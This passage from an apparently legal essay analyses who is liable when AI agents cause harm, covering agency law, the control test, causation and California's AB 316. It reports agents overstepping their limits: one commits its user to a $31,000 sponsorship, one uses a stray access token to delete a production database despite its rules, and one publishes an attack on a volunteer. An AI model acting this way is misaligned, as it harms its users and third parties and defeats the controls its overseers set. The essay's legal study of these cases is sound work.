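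According to the report, the sponsorship went against his original instructions. That could mean he had forbidden spending, or only that he had asked for something else. If he had forbidden it, the agent had no actual authority. If he had not mentioned money, he gave no express authority to buy a sponsorship, and the agent's authority would depend on whether buying one was incidental to getting a slot.

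The instruction probably did not authorise the $31,000 commitment. A small registration fee might resemble the petrol in the package example, but a reasonable assistant would not commit the founder of a tiny company to $31,000 overnight. The answer could change if Heyneman had said to get him in at any price, or had approved similar sums before.

*Ireland v. Livingston* helps the agent's side only if "arrange a speaking slot" could fairly mean a paid one. Perhaps it could, since sponsors of business events often get to speak. But once the businessman named a price, the agent had an obvious question to ask Heyneman, who would be awake in a few hours. Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave built the agent, said in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. If that happened here, the case for asking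 is stronger, because conflicting instructions are among the clearest kinds of ambiguity.

The organisers' best argument is apparent authority. They would need to point to something Heyneman himself did, such as letting the agent send messages in his name. If the businessman knew he was dealing with software, he had reason to doubt that it could commit its user to such a sum. If he thought he was texting Heyneman, he was not relying on anyone's authority to act for Heyneman, so the doctrine fits badly. The organisers could try section 2.05 instead, but they would have to show that they gave something up because of the promise. If Heyneman objected the next morning, they had little time to give anything up.

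Heyneman could also have become bound later by ratification, which can happen when a principal knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act. Taking the sponsor's slot and then refusing to pay for it might have counted as ratification, but paying about a seventh of the price just to attend looks more like a separate bargain.

The sponsorship was not a frolic either, because it was a way of getting Heyneman into Davos, even if a badly judged one. Yao reaches the same conclusion. In any case, scope of employment deals with injuries and similar wrongs, but the organisers' claim was for a contract price.

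### Attribution under the UNCITRAL model law

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation that the commission adopted in July 2024, treats the system as a tool. The agency law question of whether the principal gave authority therefore does not arise.

Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they have not, the action belongs to the person who used the system to carry it out, and an unexpected result alone does not change that. UNCITRAL's guide interprets this person as the one with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the individual steps. The agreement to sponsor would therefore almost certainly count as Heyneman's act, since he set the agent to work and stood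 to gain from the result.

Article 7 does not decide what follows from attribution. Article 8, which countries can leave out, gives the user a way to escape an unexpected action. The other party cannot rely on it if both of these conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Heyneman might satisfy the first condition. During the drafting, delegates called an action unexpected if the user, had they known of it, would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. Heyneman would have refused to pay 24,000 francs. But the test is what he could reasonably have expected, and the guide treats information about how the system works as relevant, so fewer such actions will count as unexpected as more people learn that agents overstep.

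The second condition is harder for Heyneman to meet. If the businessman believed that he was texting a founder who wanted to speak at Davos, an offer to sponsor the event would not have seemed odd. The hour would not have made him suspect an agent either, since night in San Francisco is daytime in Switzerland. Heyneman would have a much better chance if the messages had shown that software was writing them, or if he had told the organisers earlier that he had no money.

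He could therefore win under the law on authority but lose under the model law on the same facts. The model law's result is easier to defend where the organisers are concerned, because they could not see his instruction and he chose to let an agent negotiate while he slept. But the model law can bind a user to a deal that no sensible reading of the instruction allowed. Without article 8, he would have to rely on the ordinary contract rules on mistake.

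Some US law already recognises contracts that software makes. Under the Ohio statute that Trellis reproduces, an electronic agent can form a contract with an individual, and two electronic agents can form one even if no human reviewed what they did. Heyneman could not escape such a rule just by saying he had been asleep. Businesses that want more certainty can settle the matter in advance, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for them in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

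### Between the user and the developer

Whether Heyneman owed the organisers money does not decide who should ultimately bear the loss. If a human assistant had bought the sponsorship without authority, Heyneman could have been bound to the organisers but could also have claimed against the assistant for breaching the duty in section 8.09. With an AI agent, any such claim has to be against a company. The model law does not affect claims against the provider.

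Yao would first look at what the agent could do. If it could negotiate, send messages and agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step, the developer or deployer may be liable for not limiting it. If Heyneman had knowingly given it general power to make contracts, his own negligence would reduce what he could recover, but asking for a speaking slot does not by itself show that he gave it that power.

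Lee's own advice would help Heyneman's case. He told the *Times* that an agent might draft any number of emails, but people should prevent it from sending one without checking first. A company whose founder recommends that precaution would have trouble calling it impractical. The outcome would then depend on whether the product offered a setting to require this check, whether it was on by default, and whether Heyneman had turned it off.

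He might still recover little. He might have had to pay to attend Davos anyway, in which case the agent may have caused him an unpleasant morning but no financial loss. *Agents Aren't Agents* also notes that providers often use their terms of service to cap liability and send disputes to arbitration. A user may therefore be unable to recover the money even after showing that the instruction never authorised the purchase and that the developer should have prevented it.

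## Who controlled the means

People sometimes have to pay for harm they never authorised. If a bakery's van driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the bakery is liable as the driver's employer, although nobody there wanted the accident. If the bakery had hired a courier firm to make the delivery, it would usually owe the cyclist nothing, and the cyclist would claim against the courier. Courts distinguish the two arrangements by who had the right to direct how the work was done, which is known as the control test. Yao would apply this test to AI agents, and reads it as protecting most users who set a goal and leave the rest to the system.

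### The crane driver and the surgeon

The classic statement of the test comes from a tax case, *Yewens v Noakes* (1880), in which the English Court of Appeal decided whether a clerk living on business premises was a servant. Lord Justice Bramwell defined a servant as someone whose master can command how the work is done as well as what work is done, whereas a customer can only order the result.

In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith* (1946), the House of Lords had to decide who was liable for a crane driver's carelessness. The harbour board in Liverpool had hired out the crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships, and the driver injured a man on the dock. The firm had told him which cargo to move but had no say in how he worked the controls, and he testified, "I take no orders from anybody". The Lords held the board liable. The hire contract described the driver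 as the firm's servant, but the Lords did not treat that as deciding who was liable to the injured man.

A user who names a task and leaves the commands to the agent is in much the same position as the loading firm. But Viscount Simon added that if the firm had told the driver how to handle the crane and he had obeyed, it might have been liable alongside him. A user who types out the exact delete command would be in that position. The case also suggests that a provider could not escape an outsider's claim just by stating in its terms of service that the user controls the agent.

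The test worked less well for skilled workers. In 1909, the Court of Appeal cleared a London hospital of responsibility for a negligent operation, partly because its managers could not tell surgeons how to operate. By 1951, in *Cassidy v Ministry of Health*, the same court was willing to hold a hospital liable for its employed doctors even if no manager could have directed the treatment. Like those managers, a user who cannot read code is unable to supervise a coding agent's work, and on the later view this does not excuse the user from responsibility.

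US courts dealt with such cases by adding factors. The American Law Institute's second *Restatement of Agency* (1958) lists ten, starting with control over the details of the work. The third Restatement defines an employee by the principal's right to control "the manner and means" of the work and leaves the other factors to its commentary. Seven of the ten give a mixed result for an agent working on a firm's server:

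| Factor | The agent's situation | Resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Control over details | The user may dictate any command and stop the run | Employee |
| Separate business | The provider has one, the software does not | Unclear |
| Skill | High, and the user may be unable to judge it | Contractor |
| Tools and workplace | The firm supplies the server and login, the provider the model and harness | Both |
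| Length of the relationship | A few minutes per task, perhaps years of subscription | Both |
| Payment | By the month or by use, seldom by result | Employee |
| Part of the client's regular business | Yes for a software firm, perhaps not for a bakery | Depends on the firm |

### Why clients usually don't pay for a contractor's mistakes

Judges give several reasons for making employers pay for harm their workers cause. An employer can train, supervise and dismiss its workers. It profits from their work, so it should bear the cost of accidents that work causes, and it is more likely than the worker to have insurance. A contractor runs its own business, chooses its own methods, buys insurance and includes the cost in its price. The injured person can therefore still sue someone able to pay when the client is not liable.

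The UK Supreme Court kept this distinction in *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020). The bank had sent job applicants for medical examinations by a doctor who, they alleged, assaulted them. It arranged the appointments and supplied the form he filled in, but the court held that the bank was not vicariously liable because he was in business on his own account. He was free to refuse an examination, received a fee for each report and no doubt carried his own insurance. An AI agent may decline a task, but it has no business of its own, earns no fees and carries no insurance.

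### Yao's comparison with a contractor

Yao argues that the test fits agents because it separates what the user planned from what the agent planned. Heyneman asked for a speaking slot at Davos but did not choose the contacts, the negotiating position or the terms. In Yao's view, Heyneman planned only the goal, and the agent produced most of the rest, as a contractor would. If an agent chooses means that turn out to be wrongful or financially binding, Yao would hold the developer or deployer liable for not constraining the agent. The user would not automatically be liable, but would answer for means they controlled or knowingly approved.

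One difficulty is that the test concerns the right to control, which a person can have without using it. An employer who trusts a good bookkeeper to choose her own methods is still her employer. A courier whose contract leaves the route to him can refuse to take a particular road. An AI agent has no contract giving it that freedom, and its user can forbid a method or demand a list of the planned steps. So the user who typed "free up space on the server" may have had the right to control the means without using it.

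Yao could reply that this right is of little use to someone who cannot see the next command or understand it in time, and that the developer's standing instructions may override the user's. That is a good answer for an ordinary customer of a hosted service, but a weaker one for MJ Rathbun's operator, who ran the agent on their own machine and could edit its personality file.

The second difficulty is that freeing the user from liability leaves the victim with nobody to sue, as with Yao's computational frolics, unless something else makes the developer pay. Yao compares the developer to someone who gave a contractor dangerous tools and set no limits on their use. But the control test does not make a supplier of tools liable, so the victim would still have to prove a defect or carelessness.

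The comparison works better if the contractor is the company that provides the agent. That company has the skill, chooses many of the methods, can insure itself and can spread the cost of accidents over its customers. If it sells a finished service ("we will keep your servers tidy"), it is almost literally a contractor. The comparison is weaker when customers run the software themselves, as is the comparison of the provider to a legal agent.

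Even in its best form, the rule rewards users for being vague, because a user who says less about the means looks more like a client.

### Exceptions, and the user who turns off confirmations

US and English courts have recognised several exceptions to the rule that clients do not have to pay for contractors' mistakes. Before the accident, the user had switched the agent to a mode that let it run commands without asking. Suppose the backup held records belonging to the firm's customers, and one of them sues the firm. If the firm argues that it was only a client, the customer will look for one of these exceptions.

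A client is liable for a wrongful act that it ordered. In *Ellis v Sheffield Gas Consumers* (1853), a gas company with no right to dig up the streets hired a contractor to do it. A passer-by fell over stones that the contractor's men had left, and the company had to pay because the digging was unlawful. The second *Restatement of Torts* also makes a client liable for harm done under directions it gave negligently. "Delete the old backup" could fall under this exception if the firm had no right to destroy the records, or if the user should have checked what the backup held, but "Free up space" probably could not. Switching off the prompts does not help the customer here, because it orders nothing.

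A client is also liable for carelessly choosing a contractor. This exception is useful for agents because, in experiments by Qu and colleagues, the same model overstepped far more often in some harnesses than in others. A firm with technical staff could be expected to look for such figures before giving an agent access to customers' data. It would be harsh to expect the same research from a freelancer who accepted the default settings. An agent that runs without asking for confirmation is in effect a different worker from one that asks, so choosing the mode could count as part of the selection.

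Under the exception for retained control, a client who keeps control over part of the work must use it with reasonable care. A user who reads and approves every command has kept such control and can be liable for approving a bad one, while a user who turns off the approval prompts has given it up. The exception would therefore favour the less careful user. The ability to press a stop button is not enough to make that user liable. Under the Restatement's commentary, a general right to stop the work or inspect its progress does not count as retained control if the contractor is otherwise free to work in its own way.

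A neighbouring rule in the same Restatement fits best. It applies when a client should recognise that the work is likely to create a special risk to others unless someone takes particular precautions. The client must then see that someone takes them, through the contract or otherwise. A confirmation prompt before permanent deletion is such a precaution, and a user who disables the prompt without replacing it has removed that precaution. But the rule covers physical harm, and it is doubtful whether lost data counts. A court could still reach the same result by treating the firm's decision to turn off the prompts as ordinary carelessness.

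Finally, a statute or contract may give the firm a non-delegable duty to keep the records safe, in which case it stays liable with or without prompts.

Yao addresses the switch to autonomous mode more directly. If the product offered a meaningful way to review actions and the user knowingly gave it up, that choice could reduce what the user recovers or support a defence that the user accepted the risk. The waiver must be informed, specific and proportionate to the danger. For example, permission to send replies without asking would not cover inventing and publishing defamatory claims about a stranger. Yao would still call the product defective unless it gave a more detailed warning, limited the permission or checked with the user again.

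Those conditions are sensible because most prompts concern technical operations. Yao notes that Claude Code may ask before it edits files, runs commands or makes network requests, and that Codex has similar controls. A user who tires of approving test runs and turns the prompts off has learned nothing about the risk of a large payment or a libel. Yao adds that a single permission screen at setup does little when an agent runs for weeks, as OpenClaw's agents can. A waiver should therefore count most heavily against a user when the disabled prompt would have described the harmful act, as "delete this folder permanently?" would.

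### The agent as a tool in *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The contractor comparison treats the agent as a worker who performs the act that causes the harm. If the agent is a tool, the user performs that act directly. In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit took this second view of a shopping agent, though only for one purpose.

Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When users told it to, the Assistant entered their password-protected Amazon accounts to browse and buy. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that this broke the site's terms of service. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California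 statute.

Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held in that case that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords. A company that carries on after a cease-and-desist letter is then accessing the site without authorisation. In March 2026, the district court followed this reasoning and found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity, whatever the users had permitted. The court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to stop while the case went on. *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that stays kept the order from taking effect.

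The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The district court had focused on whose permission counted, but the appeal judges first considered who had accessed Amazon. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which covers people and companies. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's view that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Since the user operated the tool, the user accessed Amazon and Perplexity probably did not. The California statute is broader, but the court read it, too, as applying to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

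This reasoning relied heavily on the system's design. The opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes a loop in which the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and Ropes & Gray, in *Tool or Intruder* (2026), reads the holding as tied to that arrangement.

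Under the control test, the access would probably have counted as Perplexity's. The user said what to look for, and Perplexity's servers worked out how to get there, much as the harbour board's driver decided how to work the crane. The court knew this, but according to EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in the case, the judges did not think the instructions sent by Perplexity's servers gave it enough control to make the access its own. They were deciding who had accessed the computer, and for that question the network connection mattered more than the source of each click.

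The answer might change if Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers. Amazon would then be dealing with Perplexity's machines, even if the user typed the same request and the same model chose the same clicks. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises developers to avoid direct connections to third-party sites. That is sound advice about the CFAA, but following it does not make an agent less likely to buy the wrong thing.

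The court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution for using an agent. The CFAA is partly a criminal statute, and under the rule of lenity judges read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused. The worry about users fits awkwardly with the holding that the user did the accessing, because that holding also makes the user the person to pursue if the access was unlawful. In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

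The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, "including tort claims". They ruled on a preliminary record and sent the case back to the district court. FindLaw (2026) reports that on 18 August Amazon asked for a larger panel of the court to rehear the case.

A developer that lost a customer's data could therefore not cite the case to show that users are liable for whatever their agents do. Even if a court did extend the tool view to tort, the developer could still be liable, because a tool's maker can be liable for a defect and its user for carelessness. A bystander injured when a saw's guard falls off can sue both the carpenter and the manufacturer. The tool view thus avoids the worst problem with the contractor comparison, which removes one defendant by pretending that the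 software is another.

Treating an agent as the user's tool is a problem because ordinary tools do not choose what to work on. When a user says "free up space", the agent chooses the folder, and calling the result the user's act does little to establish whether the user did anything wrong. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, compares the case with older disputes over who acts when a customer presses a button on somebody else's system. He expects courts to look more closely at what providers do to help, and warns that at some "currently invisible" line the provider will become the actor.

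### The FTC chair on tools and instructions

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has since taken the tool view further. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to describing AI agents as if they were people. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) quotes his argument that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports his claim that when companies had described systems slipping out of human control, the trails later showed the systems doing what someone had told them to do.

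Ferguson is right that a company should not be able to blame its own software, but his example covers only the easiest case, in which the instruction names the act, such as "delete the old backup". Suppose the instruction is "free up space on the server" and the tool deletes the backup, though nobody told it to. The audit trail would show that the tool chose this means, but someone would still have to decide whether the user, the firm or the developer should have prevented that choice.

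Some agents cause harm while breaking their instructions. Brinsa cites the case of PocketOS, which had given its coding agent explicit safety rules. The agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database. It broke the rules but stayed within the access that the token gave. Dividing blame by instructions alone would leave out the people who left the token where the agent could find it and those who built a deletion command with no second check.

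In *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Hennis (2026) says that Reuters took Ferguson's remarks to be about developers, but points out that the same reasoning applies to whoever gave the instruction, including staff at a firm that deploys an agent. Ferguson's record suggests a narrower view of developers' liability than the remarks do on their own. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses is liable for a customer's misuse only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

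The remarks do not bind courts, but they indicate how the agency may approach its next cases. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls and agents that acted outside their test environments.

### The right to intervene and the effect of the wording

Control tests are good at identifying who could have stopped the harm. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawled through ducting in a factory, broke a sprinkler and caused a flood. Two companies had men there who were entitled to tell him not to. The English Court of Appeal held both companies vicariously liable, so more than one party can have control at the same time.

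Several parties usually share control over what an agent can do. In an example from Brinsa, an employee asks an agent to resolve a customer's complaint and expects a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent emails private information to the wrong person, the employee could have prevented it by asking for a draft, the employer by withholding the email account, and the developer by requiring approval. An investigator can establish this from permissions, settings and contracts, without guessing why the model wrote what it did.

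The investigator should check that each power was usable. PocketOS and Heyneman both had the right to stop their agents, but neither had a real opportunity once the run had begun, because the PocketOS agent finished within seconds and Heyneman was asleep. A developer's power to add a confirmation prompt, or a deployer's power to restrict a login, deserves more weight than a right to stop the agent that nobody could have used in time, because it does not depend on anyone watching at the right moment.

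Control tests are poor at detecting how much the wording influenced the act. For example, three users might run the same agent with the same login and settings. One types "free up space", another "delete the old backup" and a third "free up space but never touch backups". All three have the same right to direct the agent and the same ability to stop it, so a test based on the right to control treats them alike. Yao's version, based on whether the user settled the means, would separate the second user from the first. It would still be poor at showing how much "free up space" raised the chance that the agent would delete the backup. Those words can make the deletion much more likely with one agent but have no effect on another that clears out old archives by default. The user would have the same rights over both agents, and only reruns with different wording could reveal the difference.

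## Whether the instruction caused the harm

A user who had every right to direct the agent may still owe nothing, because a claimant must also show that something the user did caused the loss. Lawyers first ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, which is called the but-for test. Almost any accident has hundreds of but-for causes, some as remote as the invention of the hard disk, so lawyers then decide which are connected closely enough to the harm to carry liability. US lawyers call this second requirement legal or proximate cause.

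### Choosing the comparison

The but-for test compares what happened with a hypothetical alternative, which someone has to choose. The user who typed "free up space on the server" might instead have typed nothing, asked for routine maintenance, or added "but never touch backups".

Suppose an expert runs an agent 256 times with each wording. The agent deletes the backup 64 times after "free up space", four times after the maintenance request and once after the request with the limit. Adding the limit would have prevented 63 of the 64 deletions, or 98%. The table gives this percentage for three invented agents. The second deletes old archives in half of all runs unless the user forbids it. The third has a memory fault that drops any limit the user sets.

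| Agent | Compared with no instruction | Compared with routine maintenance | Compared with the limit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special habits | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Clears old archives by default | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Loses the user's limits | 100% | 94% | 0% |

If the user had given no instruction, the agent would have deleted nothing, so this comparison always makes the user a cause. The other two comparisons give opposite answers for the second and third agents.

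The right comparison depends on what the user is accused of doing wrong. In negligence cases, courts compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken care. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a casualty doctor sent away a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic, and the man died. The hospital was careless but not liable, because the man would have died even with proper treatment. So if the complaint is that the user left out a limit, the last column is the relevant one, and the user of the third agent has a good defence. If the complaint is that nobody should have run an agent on that server at all, it is fair to compare what happened with what would have happened without any instruction.

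The maintenance column points to the second agent's default, and so to the developer, just as a phi of zero did for a similar agent. But adding the missing limit would have prevented nearly all the deletions, so both the default and the omission can be but-for causes of the same loss.

If the firm had given the agent a login without delete rights, no deletion could have happened, so the firm has the weakest argument of the three that it didn't cause the harm. A confirmation prompt from the developer would have saved the backup only if the user had rejected the deletion. Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts, by Anthropic's figure. If this user was as likely to approve the deletion, a prompt would have had only a 7% chance of saving the backup, and its absence probably made no difference. But most prompts concern harmless commands, and people may well hesitate more over a message that names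 a backup folder and warns that nobody can restore it.

### What repeated runs can prove

The instruction may have caused the deletion even though the first agent, given the same words, spares the backup three times out of four. Most drunk drivers get home safely too, but drink still causes many of their crashes. When an agent behaves differently each time, no rerun can reproduce the run that went wrong, so the useful comparison is between how often the agent deletes the backup with those words and without them.

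In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that causation is more likely than not. The probability passes 50% when the actual wording more than doubled the rate of deletion. The Ninth Circuit applied the same arithmetic in 1995 to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, when it required the families of children with birth defects to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. By that standard, leaving out the limit caused the loss with the first two agents.

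These percentages are minimums because they assume that the alternative wording never leads to a deletion that the actual wording would have avoided. If it sometimes does, the actual wording was responsible for more of the deletions than the two rates suggest. The 0% for the second agent therefore means that the reruns provide no evidence that the user's wording caused the deletion, but it doesn't prove that the wording made no difference.

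The expert should also try several versions of the careful instruction. Gabison and Xian note that an agent's behaviour can change when someone rephrases a prompt without changing its meaning. If "never touch backups" works but "leave the backups alone" doesn't, a careful user might easily have chosen the version that fails.

Reruns don't help when nobody knows which model acted. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched it between models from several companies, and no public record shows which one wrote the attack on Scott Shambaugh. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) suggests market share liability for such cases. The California Supreme Court created that rule in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) for women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women could not identify the manufacturer, so the rule made each company pay according to its share of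 the market.

Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to extend the rule beyond DES, partly because it suits interchangeable products, but she thinks AI models are similar enough. The experiments by Qu and colleagues are evidence against this, since even a single model behaved very differently from one harness to another. A company whose product rarely oversteps could fairly object to paying by market share for harm done by one that often does.

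### Foreseeability and the scope of the risk

Suppose the firm's technician works all night to recover the lost records and crashes his car on the way home. The deletion is a but-for cause of the crash, yet hardly anyone would make the user pay for it. Courts have traditionally explained such results by saying the defendant could not have foreseen the harm.

Under section 29 of the American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts*, a defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. A man who hands a loaded gun to a child is careless because the child might shoot someone. If the child drops the gun on a friend's foot and breaks a toe, the man is not liable, because the risk of a broken toe is not what made handing over the gun careless.

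The deletion of the backup easily passes this test for the firm, because the reason not to give an agent unlimited delete rights is that it might delete something valuable. It also passes for the user if the user's fault was leaving out a limit that would have protected the backup. The technician's crash fails the test for both the firm and the user.

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely it is described. Anybody could have foreseen that an agent might do something its user didn't want, even though nobody could have foreseen that this agent would choose that folder because its files had gone unopened for months. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) discusses an accident from October 2023 that raises the same problem. After a collision, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a trapped pedestrian while pulling over, because its software had misclassified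 the collision and followed its normal routine. It was easy to predict that a car might need to stay where it was after hitting someone, even though that exact sequence was hard to predict.

Lior argues that courts should describe the harm in general terms when they ask whether it was foreseeable. She divides AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and alignment failures, in which the system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. She thinks the first two cause little trouble for the law. An individual alignment failure is very hard to predict, but experts warn about alignment failures as a class, and companies sell the systems knowing this. If courts required the particular failure to be foreseeable, both companies and users could escape liability by pointing to the alignment problem. The Restatement leaves how generally to describe the harm to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever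 decides the facts, so Lior sees no need for a new rule.

Lior's argument is persuasive against a developer who says that nobody could have predicted this deletion. But a harm can also be described too generally to rule anything out. Lior cites the thought experiment of an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips to argue that catastrophic harm from AI is foreseeable. If a description that general is enough, foreseeability no longer limits liability for anything an AI system does.

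Yao instead objects that general foreseeability helps to show that someone had a duty to take care, but does not divide fault among several people who all had one. The user, the firm and the developer could each foresee that an agent might delete the wrong thing, so Lior's test gives the same result for all three. Yao also thinks that if courts required the specific mechanism to be foreseeable, they would end up inventing foresight after the event.

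The scope-of-risk rule helps determine how specifically to describe the harm, because it ties the description to the precaution that each party omitted. For the developer who left out a confirmation prompt, the relevant risk is that an agent will destroy something irreplaceable before anyone can object. For the company that built the agent behind the Davos sponsorship, it is that an agent trying to please its user will promise money the user doesn't have. A spending cap makes sense even if no one could foresee the details of the Davos case. The rule doesn't set each party's share of the blame, but it allows the answer to differ from one party to the next. For example, a user who had no reason to know that the server held backups omitted no obvious precaution against losing them, even if everyone knows that agents make mistakes.

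### Whether the agent's choice breaks the chain

Sometimes a later act relieves an earlier actor of responsibility. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into the bracken beside a forest. If an ordinary breeze carries the flames into the trees, he caused the forest fire. If the flames are about to die out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. On their view, the first person's act no longer counts as the cause when someone else acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the situation to bring about the harm. A later act done by mistake or under threat usually doesn't have this effect.

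The agent is a poor match for the stranger, though a user might compare them because the agent chose the backup when it could have emptied a cache. Hart and Honoré's rule concerns people, and it depends on the later actor knowing what they are doing and meaning to do it. When a person breaks the chain, responsibility also moves to someone who can bear it, whereas here it would move to software that no court can order to pay.

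The agent's choice is more like the breeze than a free human act. But Hart and Honoré also thought that an extraordinary coincidence could break the causal chain, even if nobody intended it. A user could therefore accept that the agent was not free and still argue that its behaviour was abnormal enough to break the chain. Deleting large old files to free up space is not abnormal. Researching a volunteer's life and publishing an attack on him because he rejected some code was much stranger, at least in February 2026. An operator who sets up a similar agent now, after the publicity, would find it harder to call such an attack extraordinary.

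Even a free human choice does not always break the chain of causation. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp while their guards slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the yacht's owners could sue the government department responsible for the guards, because the guards were there to prevent that kind of harm. Under section 34 of the Restatement, the earlier actor similarly remains liable if the later act is among the risks that made the earlier conduct wrongful. Mukherjee and Chang apply this to AI, arguing that when a developer builds a system prone to a certain harm, the system's harmful act is that risk coming true and cannot be an intervening cause. When an agent abandons the user's goal, Yao likewise treats the decision to build it without a mandatory check as the proximate cause.

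Lior goes further and argues that nothing an AI agent does can fall outside its principal's liability, because people build it only to serve set functions. That prevents anyone from blaming the software, but it leaves open who the principal is. She says it is whoever can best influence the agent by monitoring and guiding it. This is usually the developer in the early stages, and increasingly the operator or owner as agents become common.

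People also act in these chains, and their choices can matter more than the agent's. If the harness had shown the message "delete this folder permanently?" and the user had clicked yes, the developer could argue that the click broke the chain. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, that argument should succeed only if the user knew what the click would destroy. A user who was shown the folder's name but not its contents could have made an honest mistake. Mukherjee and Chang add that a user's failure to step in cannot break the chain if the developer's design hid what the agent was doing.

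### What California's AB 316 bars

California has dealt with part of this by statute. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, announced that AB 316 had become law. Under the text reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly did the harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

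Defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence under the statute, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and can offer evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

These exceptions respond to a concern from Technet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce that judges would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2025 analysis, *AB 316* (2025), says that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still rebut it. Senators nevertheless amended the bill on 2 September to clarify this. The California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis, *AB 316* (2025), says that no defendant was known to have won with the barred defence. Its only example of a defendant trying it is the Canadian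 airline that called its chatbot a separate legal entity.

In the backup case, the developer could not argue that it owes nothing because the agent decided on its own to delete the folder. Neither could the user or the firm, since both used the AI. The developer could still argue that the user's wording caused the agent's choice, that the firm should have restricted the login, or that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. These arguments all rely on evidence about what the agent did and why, so the statute limits what a defendant can conclude from that evidence more than it limits the evidence.

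One phrase in the exceptions awkwardly lists evidence about causation under affirmative defences, which a defendant has to prove, although the plaintiff normally has to prove causation. The Judiciary Committee's analysis suggests that legislators did not mean to shift the burden. A defendant might also name the agent as the "other entity" whose fault counts, but a court would probably reject this as the same defence the law bars. In practice, any division of the loss has to be among people and organisations, with no share assigned to the agent.

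### Weighing each party's link to the harm

Mukherjee and Chang propose organising the evidence through a method they call operational agency. An investigator first examines the AI system for traces of human decisions, using its goals to stand in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safeguards for care. The investigator then draws a graph with a point for each person, company and AI system, adds arrows to show who or what influenced whom or what, and weights each arrow as heavy, moderate or light. The AI systems appear on the graph, but only people and companies can be liable.

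In the main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The developer's arrow is heavy because it had rewarded the agent mainly for collecting data quickly, its own tests had shown that the agent would copy material illegally, and its only safeguard was a list of blocked sites. The user's arrow is light because the request was innocent and the interface did not reveal the extra agents. In a second version, the user knows the agent's habits and tells it to get around a competitor's access restrictions, so the user's arrow is heavy too.

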